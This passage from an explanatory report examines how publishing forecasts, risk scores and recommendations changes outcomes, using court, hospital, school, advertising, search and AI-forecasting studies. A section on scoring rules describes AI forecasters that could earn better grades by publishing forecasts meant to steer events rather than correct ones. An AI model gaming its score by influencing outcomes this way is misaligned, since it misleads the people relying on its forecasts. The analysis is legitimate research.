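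Investors also see forecasts, and they react to one another. In *Credit Ratings and Investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2025) built a laboratory version of Goldstein and Huang's model. Participants in groups of five each received a noisy private estimate of a firm's finances, then decided whether to buy its bonds. In one version of the experiment, they also saw a public rating, which could be too generous. A computer determined the rating and the firm's choices. A firm with enough money took a safe project, one with less took a risky project, and one that could not cover its losses defaulted.

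Good ratings attracted more buyers, which led some firms to take the safe project and let others gamble on the risky one when they would otherwise have defaulted. Bad ratings drove buyers away, so more weak firms defaulted. Overall, fewer firms took risky projects when there was a rating. The ratings worked mainly by changing what participants expected others to do, as Boot and Milbourn's account of ratings as focal points predicts.

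The agency in this experiment knew each firm's finances exactly, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real agencies know. It is useful because it included a version without ratings, in which participants formed their own beliefs, which Boot and Milbourn's model does not specify. The ratings followed a fixed rule, so an analyst could work out what rating each unrated firm would have had and check how well those ratings predicted default when nobody saw them.

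### A pretrial risk score in Wisconsin

When police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest someone, a court official decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. Further rules turn the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

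*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomized trial of such a score in real courts. Staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout of it only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned case numbers in order, and prosecutors could not manipulate them. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The table gives rates calculated from the published counts for 1,891 people in the first year, each followed for 12 months.

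| Event | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Showing judges the score changed which people had to pay bail more than it changed how many did. Judges' decisions matched its recommendation in about 70% of cases when they could not see it and in 75.5% when they could. The final results (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*) show a larger shift at high scores. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was visible and 58% when it was not. Missed court dates, new crimes and days in jail still did not differ significantly between the two groups.

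Griffin and colleagues suggest that the formula classified risk poorly and that bail did little to deter misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with bail. If that is right, moving 13% of high-scoring people from signature bonds to bail would change their rate of misconduct by about 0.65 percentage points.

Because the disclosure effect was so small, deployed accuracy should be close to skill in this court. Another of the study's findings is therefore more informative about skill than it would normally be. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. This figure combines cases with hidden and visible scores, but that should hardly matter here. The more serious problem is that it excludes people who never got out of jail. If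 they were the riskiest of the people with high scores, the figure would understate the score's skill.

An analyst could do a cleaner calculation by computing an AUC for each score from only the hidden half of the trial, where judges made their usual decisions. The public first-year data include 943 hidden cases, with 276 missed court dates, 264 people with new crimes and 49 with new violent crimes. The AUC for violent crime would be imprecise, but the others would be precise enough to distinguish a useful score from a nearly useless one.

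### Did the score help judges?

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same first-year data to study a different question, whether judges' decisions were correct. They count a decision as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would misbehave on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who would not. Nobody observes how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, a difficulty known as selective labels.

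Randomization avoids this problem because people who would behave well on a signature bond make up the same share of each half, on average. If judges who see the score give signature bonds to more of these people, they must demand needless bail from correspondingly fewer. In the raw counts for new crimes, the share of cases in which someone received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble rose from 52.4% to 53.1% when judges saw the score, so needless bail must have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The judges' error rate, which combines the two kinds of mistake, fell by about 1.7 points, which is well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in a more elaborate analysis.

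Judges were never required to follow the score, so the data could only put bounds on how it would have performed by itself. Those bounds were tight enough to show that its recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges' own decisions. This doesn't establish how well the score predicts, because a formula that ranked people well could still lose this comparison if its cut-off was too strict. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without the score demanded it in 25%.

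They also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between bail and a signature bond. It too would have demanded more needless bail than the judges did. Llama 3 played no part in the trial, so nobody could have acted on its answers. Any model that can score stored cases could be tested the same way, and the hidden half of the trial would measure its skill in a court without risk scores. The test would be fair only if the model had not learned the outcomes in training.

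### Hospital wards and schools

The CONCERN system uses nurses' behavior to estimate which hospital patients are getting worse. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it updates a risk score every hour based on signs of extra surveillance, such as how often and when nurses assess a patient. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) reports a cluster-randomized trial of the system, which randomly assigned hospital units, rather than individual patients, to use it or not.

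The trial covered 74 units in two American health systems over a year. NEJM Journal Watch, a summary service for doctors, gives hospital death rates of 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports 60,893 hospital stays and a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death. Stays were 11.2% shorter, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

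These measure benefit, not skill. The comparison units could provide evidence of skill, since they had about half the stays and a death rate of 0.95% implies roughly 290 deaths. If the software calculated scores there without displaying them, an analyst could compute the AUC for death directly. If it did not, the analyst might be able to reconstruct the scores from the times of nurses' entries, provided the records include those times.

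As with the first Epic sepsis model, a good AUC in those units might mostly reflect what staff already suspected. The score could still help the doctors, who may not know how worried the nurses are. In the units that see the score, but not in the comparison units, seeing it could also change its input, because a nurse who sees a high score may check the patient more often and so raise the next score.

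*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* tested an alert based on a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In this 2024 trial of 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, doctors in the alert group received warnings about patients with a high predicted risk of death. The trial met its main goal. Patients in both groups had recordings, so the system can also score the comparison group. That group's death rate at each score would measure the system's predictive skill. The difference in death rates between the high-risk patients in the two groups would measure the effect of the warnings.

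The largest trial in schools tested a much simpler forecast. Faria and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Students on Track for Graduation*, randomly assigned 73 American high schools with about 38,000 students either to adopt an early-warning system or to continue as before. The system flagged students with poor attendance, failed courses or bad behaviour, and guided school teams in choosing help for them and following it up. After a year, 10% of students in schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the others, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%.

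The trial measured the combined effect of the flags and the teams' work. A school might have gained as much from meeting regularly to discuss absent students, without any flags. The comparison schools are useful for testing skill because the flags follow fixed rules and use records that schools already keep. An analyst could identify which students at those schools the system would have flagged early in the year, then count how many later failed courses or left without graduating. Graduation would be the better outcome to use, because absence and course failure also trigger the flags.

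### Objections to hiding scores

Staff who see scores for some cases may learn to recognise similar cases when the score is hidden. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that being told the right answer after each case helps people judge the accuracy of both their own decisions and an AI's advice. The review treats such learning as an advantage, but in a trial it reduces the difference between the groups. Suppose a group's readmission rate is 30% under the old practice and 10% when staff see the score. If staff learn enough to achieve half of the benefit without seeing it, the rate when the score is hidden will be 20%. The trial will then underestimate the effect of showing the score, and an accurate forecast of 30% under the old practice will look too high.

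A hospital can reduce the problem by randomizing wards or doctors instead of patients, as long as few staff move between the groups. However, randomizing 60,000 patients by ward, across 74 wards, gives a less precise estimate than randomizing them individually. The analyst can also compare hidden cases from the start of the trial with later ones. If staff are learning from the scores, the outcomes of high-scoring hidden cases should move towards those of disclosed cases. In Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues used only each person's first case in the study. Their evidence was consistent with judges' decisions being unaffected by whether they had seen scores in earlier cases.

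Another objection is that people still intervene in cases where the forecast is hidden. Wisconsin judges without the score still had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the person's criminal record, job or family. These judges also tended to be harsher towards people with high hidden scores. If their decisions prevented misconduct, the score would look less accurate than if everyone had been released.

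The outcome when a forecast is withheld includes the effects of usual practice by definition, so their presence is not a fault in the trial. But a score with a low AUC in one holdout might still be valuable where staff are less experienced. Measuring the risk under no treatment requires randomizing the treatment itself, which is acceptable only when nobody knows whether it helps.

The most common gap is that trials of benefit do not report skill. As with the Epic Deterioration Index, a benefit may come from the team that responds to an alert rather than from the accuracy of the score. Even if high-scoring patients benefited most, that would not show that accuracy was the cause, since staff may have given those patients more attention.

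Researchers can usually fill this gap without running a second trial. They need to save the hidden scores, keep the model unchanged and publish the outcome rate at each score level, separately for hidden and disclosed cases. For Wisconsin's score for new crimes, that would be a table with six rows and two columns.

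## Recommendation and search systems

A recommender usually acts on its scores directly, whereas the judges in Dane County could ignore a risk score. The software predicts which videos a visitor will click and puts the most promising ones at the top of the page. People tend to click what they see first, so each click partly reflects the placement. If visitors click the top video 12% of the time and the tenth 3% of the time, as predicted, the system may have predicted their interests accurately, or the difference may come only from where the videos were placed.

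For a recommender, disclosure means displaying an item because of its score. The withheld outcome is what a user would choose, or value, if the platform calculated the score but didn't use it to recommend anything. The user could still search, browse a plain list or follow a friend's link. Skill is how well the scores predict withheld outcomes.

A recommender's measured skill depends on whether the outcome is what people choose or what they value. Suppose a listener would love an obscure band but would never have found it alone. A recommender that gives the band a high score is wrong about the listener's unaided choice but right about what the listener would value. In a catalogue of a million songs, the chance of an unaided play is close to zero for almost every song, so a test based only on unaided choices would penalise a system for being good at discovery. A platform can get closer to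 measuring value by playing songs to randomly chosen listeners and asking for ratings. Most of the available evidence uses clicks, which are a poor measure of value because people often regret them.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a platform can change people's behaviour. Number the users from 1 to $N$, and let $z_i$ be what user $i$ does now. Let $F$ be the set of actions open to the platform, such as the ranking formulas it could adopt, and $z_i(f)$ what the user would do if it took action $f$. Then

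$$P = \max_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[\text{distance}(z_i,\, z_i(f))\big].$$

The distance could be the change in how many hours a user spends on some kind of video. For each action, the formula averages this change over all users, and it then takes the largest average. If the most influential way of ranking videos would change viewing by an average of half an hour per user, performative power is half an hour. An investigator can also apply the formula to the people who make the videos, who may change a video's length or subject to suit the ranking.

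Performative power, $P$, limits how much deployed accuracy can differ from skill. Suppose $z_i$ is 1 if user $i$ clicks an item and 0 otherwise, and one of the platform's possible actions is to stop recommending. The click rates with and without recommendations can then differ by at most $P$, so a platform with almost no performative power could treat its click records as evidence of skill. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a small change in the data can change the model's error only slightly, a platform with little performative power gains little by steering people and can do almost as well by learning from existing data.

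Both results need an upper bound on $P$, but experiments usually provide a lower bound, because they test only a few actions and the platform may have stronger ones. The easiest action to test is a swap. Suppose a page has two slots, and let $\beta$ be the change in the proportion of users who choose the first item when the platform swaps it with the second. A small change to the scores could make this swap for everyone, so the swap is one of the actions in $F$, and $P$ is at least as large as its effect. If the distance adds up the changes in a user's chance of choosing each item, it is at least as large as the change for the first item alone, so $P \geq \beta$.

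The argument assumes no interference between users. An experiment normally swaps the items for some users while everyone else sees the old order. If people share videos with friends, swapping the items for everyone could have a different effect from the one the experiment measured.

### Advertisements that narrowly won a slot

Google ranks search ads by combining the advertiser's bid with a quality score, which depends mainly on how many clicks Google expects the ad to get and how relevant it is. A high click forecast therefore helps an ad reach a higher slot, and the higher slot brings it more clicks. *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2015) isolates the effect of the slot with a regression discontinuity, comparing ads that narrowly beat a rival for a higher slot with ads that narrowly lost.

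An advertiser can't normally see its rivals' scores, so it doesn't know which contests were close. Zimmerman (2015) explains in *Sridhar Narayanan*, a Stanford business school article, how two researchers got around this. A large retailer had bought three competitors but let them keep advertising separately for a time, so the researchers had data from four companies that had been bidding independently.

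Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display. The average click rate in the second slot was about 2.3%, so Hardt and colleagues put the increase at 21% and use it as a lower bound on Google's performative power over advertising clicks. According to Zimmerman, moving from the third slot to the second did not increase clicks, although advertisers paid much more for the second slot. Moving from seventh to sixth increased clicks by 19.5%.

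These effects were sometimes only a third or a quarter as large as a simple comparison of slots would suggest. The rest of the gap between slots came from differences between the ads, which Google had ranked partly by its forecasts of clicks. This is some evidence that the forecasts had skill, but the ranking also depended on bids, and a company may bid more for searches in which it expects its ad to do well. The rest of the gap therefore reflects the advertisers' knowledge as well as Google's.

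The estimates also apply only to close contests. Narayanan and Kalyanam found larger effects for smaller advertisers and for searches where consumers had little experience of the company. A famous shop may get its clicks whichever slot its ad is in, so a correction based on the average ad would be too large for some companies and too small for others.

### Sudden traffic to a product

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, asked how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations would have happened without them. Someone who visits a page about winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway because of the cold weather. Interest in the two products rises and falls together, so counting clicks overstates the recommendation's effect.

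Researchers examined nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people, from September 2013 to May 2014, and found 4,774 surges in which daily visits to one product suddenly rose to at least five times their usual level. They kept the roughly 90% of surges during which direct visits to the products recommended on the surging product's page stayed fairly steady. Interest in the recommended products had probably not changed in these cases, so any additional clicks on them came from more people seeing the recommendation.

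Suppose a product normally gets 100 visits a week, which lead to 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 1,000 additional visits, which lead to 30 additional clicks. The recommendations therefore cause clicks on about 3% of visits. In an ordinary week that would be 3 clicks, so the other 9 of the 12 would probably have happened anyway.

The real estimate was also about 3%, which implied that recommendations caused at most a quarter of the clicks on them. At least 75% were what Sharma and colleagues call convenience clicks, where the link only saved the user a search. This is good evidence that the recommender had found products people already wanted, even if it produced fewer extra sales than a retailer might have hoped for. A full test of skill would also require knowing which other products those people would have looked at. If most would have visited a bestseller anyway, for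 example, a list of bestsellers might have predicted their choices equally well.

The 75% figure could be too high or too low. Requiring steady interest favours products with less appealing recommendations, which makes the recommender look less influential than it is. But the study removes one product's recommendations at a time. If Amazon removed them all, people would expect to search more and might find more products themselves. The study also covers only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which was not personalised, and it over-represents ebooks.

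A randomized trial gives some support to the estimate. About 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came through recommendations, so if the recommender caused a quarter of those, it was responsible for roughly 8% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which a Latin American shopping site randomly gave or denied recommendations to 600,000 users for a month. Recommendations increased page views per user by 5–9%, which is similar to the Amazon figure, though the two sites may have had quite different customers.

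### Music charts turned upside down

A list of the most popular songs is a simple recommender. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether a false list could become true because people saw it. They created an online market where 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands, then inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded.

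For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. An analyst who checked the inverted chart against later downloads would therefore have judged it accurate for many songs, even though the researchers had reversed the order. But the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs eventually recovered.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* gives a theoretical explanation of this kind of recovery. If enough people ignore the chart and choose what they think is best, their choices raise the better song's count, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too. Whether the better song wins depends on how many people ignore the chart at the start. A deployed system's record could therefore be misleading for a long time before it improved.

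An earlier experiment with 14,341 participants, *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), included people who could not see what others had downloaded. Their choices are outcomes with the chart withheld, so an analyst could measure a chart's skill by how well it predicted them. When people could see the counts, the best songs rarely did poorly, but quality only partly determined success. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. A real chart therefore probably has some skill, but less than the large gap in downloads between its top and bottom suggests.

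### Rearranged search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on Google without Google's help. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. Before each page of search results appeared, the extension randomly left it alone, swapped two of the first three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and early users gave no sign of noticing them. The analysis covered 45,625 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024, nearly all of them on Google.

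| Change to the page | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | Its share fell from 43% to 24% |
| First result moved to third place | Its share fell by 27 points |
| Second result moved to third place | It lost 39% of its clicks |

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Google could have adopted any of these orders, and its click records would have seemed to support the choice. Each order was therefore close to performatively stable.

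The experiment also provides some evidence of skill. Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than its second or third choice did when the extension put them there. Chance decided which of the three appeared in first place, so the difference came from the results themselves. Google's ranking evidently contained information about what people wanted, but this doesn't show that people would have found the same pages without a search engine.

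Advertisements and shopping boxes also took clicks from ordinary results. Shopping boxes received 22.4% of clicks on pages that had them, and most of those clicks would otherwise have gone to ordinary results. On pages that normally had a box, adding advertisements and a box and moving the first result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The researchers imagine a rival service that gets 80% of its visits through Google, and 70% of those while it ranks first or second. If a change to the page removed about 53% of those clicks, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the service's traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a platform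 needs both strong control over clicks and a large share of a site's traffic to have this much power.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, which makes the result more credible. Larger changes would have been harder to test. The Commission's case included an experiment on Bing, but it ended after a week because it harmed the quality of the results.

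### Random slots and reweighted clicks

A platform can run such tests itself by keeping a *random exploration slot*, a place on the page that it fills with items chosen at random. It records each item's hidden score and whether the user chose the item. Every item gets the same prominence, so if high-scoring items attract more clicks, the scores contain information about users' interests. This measures how people respond to an item in a standard slot, which is slightly different from measuring what they would find by themselves.

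Filling a slot completely at random would often show people things they don't want. A cheaper method favours items with high scores but gives every item some chance of appearing. The analyst then corrects for the unequal chances with inverse probability weighting, the method introduced earlier for hospital records. It is more dependable here because the platform set the chances itself and doesn't have to guess how a doctor chose. If $C_i$ is 1 when visit $i$ led to a click and $p_i$ was the chance of showing item $a$ on that visit, the estimated click rate if the platform had shown $a$ on all $n$ visits is

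$$\hat{r}_a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\ a\ \text{shown}} \frac{C_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits, half of them from sports fans, and shows either a football match (video A) or a comedy (video B) on each visit.

| Visitors | Video | Chance of being shown | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fans | A | 90% | 450 | 90 | 100 |
| Others | A | 10% | 50 | 2 | 20 |
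| Sports fans | B | 10% | 50 | 9 | 90 |
| Others | B | 90% | 450 | 45 | 50 |

In the raw log, A has 92 clicks from 500 displays (18.4%), and B has 54 from 500 (10.8%). A's raw rate is higher because the site showed it mostly to sports fans, who click more on both videos. After weighting, A has 120 clicks per 1,000 visits and B has 140. If the site had to show everyone the same video, B would be the better choice.

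The site can use the same log to evaluate a rule it has never used. A rule that always showed A to sports fans and B to everyone else would get 100 + 50 weighted clicks, a rate of 15%. Choosing a video at random would give 13%, so matching videos to people adds only 2 percentage points. A platform that reported the 15% as its recommender's accuracy would mostly be counting clicks it could get by choosing at random.

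As with hospital records, weighting fails for items that had no chance of being shown and is unstable for items that had only a tiny chance. Unlike a hospital, the platform can easily avoid both problems by giving every item a minimum chance of being shown, but it will then show more unwanted items.

Ranked lists need a further correction because users may not notice the lower slots. In the search experiment, the first result got about 1.8 times as many clicks (43/24) in first place as in second. An analyst might count each click in the second slot 1.8 times to correct for this. That works only if position affects all items in the same proportion, and the advertising study suggests it does not. If a famous shop gets as many clicks in the second slot as in the first, multiplying its second-slot clicks by 1.8 would overrate it.

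### When tastes and attention move

Recommendations can change what people like as well as what they notice. Suppose a new listener would choose jazz for 20% of plays. The platform recommends jazz for a year, the listener grows fond of it, and jazz now makes up 40% of the music they search for on their own. If the system predicts 40%, a random slot or a week without recommendations may confirm the prediction. The prediction is accurate for the listener's current taste, but a short test can't show that the system helped create that taste.

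A *long-term holdout* can measure how personalised recommendations change what users choose. The platform picks a random group of new users and gives them no personalised recommendations for months or years. The analyst scores all users, inside and outside the holdout, on the first day and keeps the scores. If jazz stays at 20% in the holdout and reaches 40% among the other users, the additional 20 points are a disclosure effect. A holdout of existing users would be much less informative because they would already have received a year of recommendations.

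In a long holdout, people who get worse recommendations may leave, and those who stay may be unusually good at finding music for themselves. The platform also still has some influence on people in the holdout, since they hear songs from friends and choose from the same catalogue. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform could reward video makers for consistency, which would make their audiences easier to predict. People in the holdout would also choose from these more predictable videos, so the system would seem better at predicting people when it had actually changed what they could watch.

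Competition for attention causes a different error. Two equally good songs on a page might each get 40 plays if neither were promoted. If the platform promotes one, that song might get 60 plays and the other 20. In a test that promotes one at random, promotion would appear to triple a song's plays, even though the total stays at 80. The unpromoted song's 20 plays would also underestimate its withheld outcome of 40, so an accurate forecast of 40 would look twice as high as it should be.

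The same problem arises when a hospital withholds some patients' scores and gives its follow-up places to everyone else. The platform can avoid it by randomly assigning some users to a holdout group that sees a page with no promoted songs. Even then, a song that gains listeners among other users may rise in a public chart that both groups see. Hiding the chart from the holdout group, as the 2006 music experiment did, prevents it from influencing what that group plays.

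### AI assistants that recommend or buy

Researchers can apply the same tests to an AI assistant that answers a shopping question with a few products, but the effect sizes above were measured on lists of links and may not be the same for assistants. A researcher can move a link down a page without changing its text, but an assistant usually explains its choice. Swapping its first two products would also require swapping the reasons, so the test would measure the effects of position and argument together. One way to separate them would be to randomize the order of the products before the assistant writes its answer.

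When a shopping assistant also makes the purchase, the user makes no separate choice for it to predict. Its accuracy in deployment is therefore 100% unless the user cancels the order or returns the product. To measure skill, the developer could have the assistant record its pick for each user in a random group without showing it to them, then let them shop for themselves. If 30% of them chose the product recorded for them and 25% chose the bestseller in the same category, the assistant would have predicted unaided choices slightly better than a rule that always predicts the bestseller. The users' later ratings would help to show whether the other 70% had found something better or had missed a product they would have preferred.

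## AI forecasts of public events

A published forecast of an election, epidemic or financial crisis usually leaves no comparison group because it reaches everyone, whereas a recommender can show different pages to different users. A forecaster who answers hundreds of questions could keep a random share of the answers private as a holdout. Comparing the two sets of questions would give an estimate of the average effect of publishing a forecast, but not the effect of a single forecast on a particular election.

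### How accurate AI forecasters are

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly pits AI systems ("bots") against professional forecasters with strong records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how far a team of bots trailed the professionals, in average points per question.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
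| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best humans still have an edge. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with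 a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus contest used current human forecasts and produced a similar result.

Few people act on contest forecasts, so these results probably reflect skill more closely than a bank's default table does. The reference forecast matters more here. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public forecast. The benchmark gives entrants this price, and an entrant that simply copied it would do well. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 442 entrants that did worse than the price and none that did better after a correction for the number of entrants tested. Matching superforecasters on those questions is therefore weak evidence that a system has information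 that the market price doesn't reflect.

### Do AI forecasts already influence people?

People can consult an AI system before making their own forecasts, so its answers could affect events even if nobody publishes them. If the main systems give similar answers, people who consult different systems are influenced much as if they had all read the same newspaper.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 Metaculus questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. A fair comparison would need human errors on the same questions.

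Spiro also looked for signs that AI answers had influenced the Metaculus crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, a 10-point gap between the models and the crowd's earlier forecast was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points towards the models (95% interval −0.27 to +0.73).

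The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used answers from later models instead of the answers ChatGPT's first users saw, which would make any real influence harder to detect. The crowd was much more accurate than these models, so it had little reason to defer to them. Forecasters have more reason to defer to systems that match the best humans.

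AI systems could also influence public forecasts by betting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder who said that an AI forecaster had turned 35 dollars into 2 million on a prediction market. Bets on that scale could move the prices that other people read as forecasts. A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need better methods.

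### When no correct forecast exists

If publishing a forecast can change the outcome, "correct" needs a more careful definition. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast $F$ of an outcome $Y$ correct if

$$F = P(Y \mid do(F)).$$

The term $do(F)$ means that somebody issues the forecast $F$. A forecast of 30% is correct if the event has a 30% chance once the forecast is public. Such a value is called a *fixed point*. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point must exist when outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts.

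When the response to a forecast is not smooth, there may be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak is certain. A forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%. Every forecast is wrong, however much the forecaster knows about the disease.

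If officials react gradually, so that the chance of distancing equals the forecast $F$, the chance of an outbreak is $1 - F$ and a forecast of 50% is correct. If officials would do nothing without a forecast, the risk of an outbreak when the forecast is withheld is 100%. A correct published forecast can therefore be 50 points away from the forecast that would show the most skill.

An event can also have several correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because of how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. As with Manso's rating agencies, accuracy alone cannot determine which one to publish.

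### Why a good grade can reward influence

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if reporting what they believe gives forecasters their best expected grade, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected grade. The Brier score is strictly proper when forecasts do not affect outcomes.

Let $q$ be the true chance of the event after the forecaster publishes $F$. The expected Brier score is

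$$(F - q)^2 + q(1 - q).$$

The first term is the forecast's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when $q$ is 50%. Any forecaster can reduce the first term, but only one that can influence the event can also reduce the second, by pushing $q$ towards 0% or 100%.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance if the published forecast is 60%, and each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by half a point. The correct forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). A forecast of 100% raises the true chance to 80%, for an expected score of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. This is the best expected score available, even though the forecast is 20 points too high. If each extra point raised the true chance by only a fifth of a point, the forecast with the best expected score would be about 63%, and the true chance would be about 61%.

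Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case in which only one forecast is correct but another scores better. For a broad class of smooth responses to the forecast, a forecast between the extremes is almost never both correct and best-scoring. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

The problem is small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. For yes-or-no questions graded by the Brier score, their results imply that the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most half the influence. For example, if each percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by at most 0.1 points, the error is at most 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

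Other scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast on a yes-or-no question as close to correct as desired, but they may have to charge a human expert millions of dollars for a mistake near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents for the same mistake near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

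These results concern incentives, not how deployed forecasters have been observed to behave. An AI system trained only on old questions gets no reward for influence, because its answers cannot change what happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes two ways the problem could still arise. A system might search for the forecast with the best expected grade, or competition might favour systems that do well on live questions, including those that do well by influencing the outcome.

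### Forecasts conditional on a response

In the epidemic example, the forecaster could say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are correct whatever officials decide. Let $A$ be the officials' action. Boeken and colleagues call the target *forecast-invariant* when

$$P(Y \mid A, do(F)) = P(Y \mid A),$$

which means that once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. They prove that if an analyst knows only which things can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the action carries all of the forecast's influence.

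That condition is hard to meet for public events. If frightened readers stay at home before officials act, the forecast also affects the epidemic through their behaviour. Hudson gives a smaller example, in which a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying the meals. If the forecast is that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant, the professor might order a cheaper meal there and have a worse lunch as a result. Specifying the actions in more detail reduces the problem. But an election forecast influences voters directly, and conditioning it on every vote would leave nothing to predict.

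Even when the condition holds, a forecaster may gain by misreporting, because the world tests only the forecast for the action that somebody takes. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which open a separate market for each possible action. The decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this can go wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind power:

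| Investment | Market's forecast of a profit | Last trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 67% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% |

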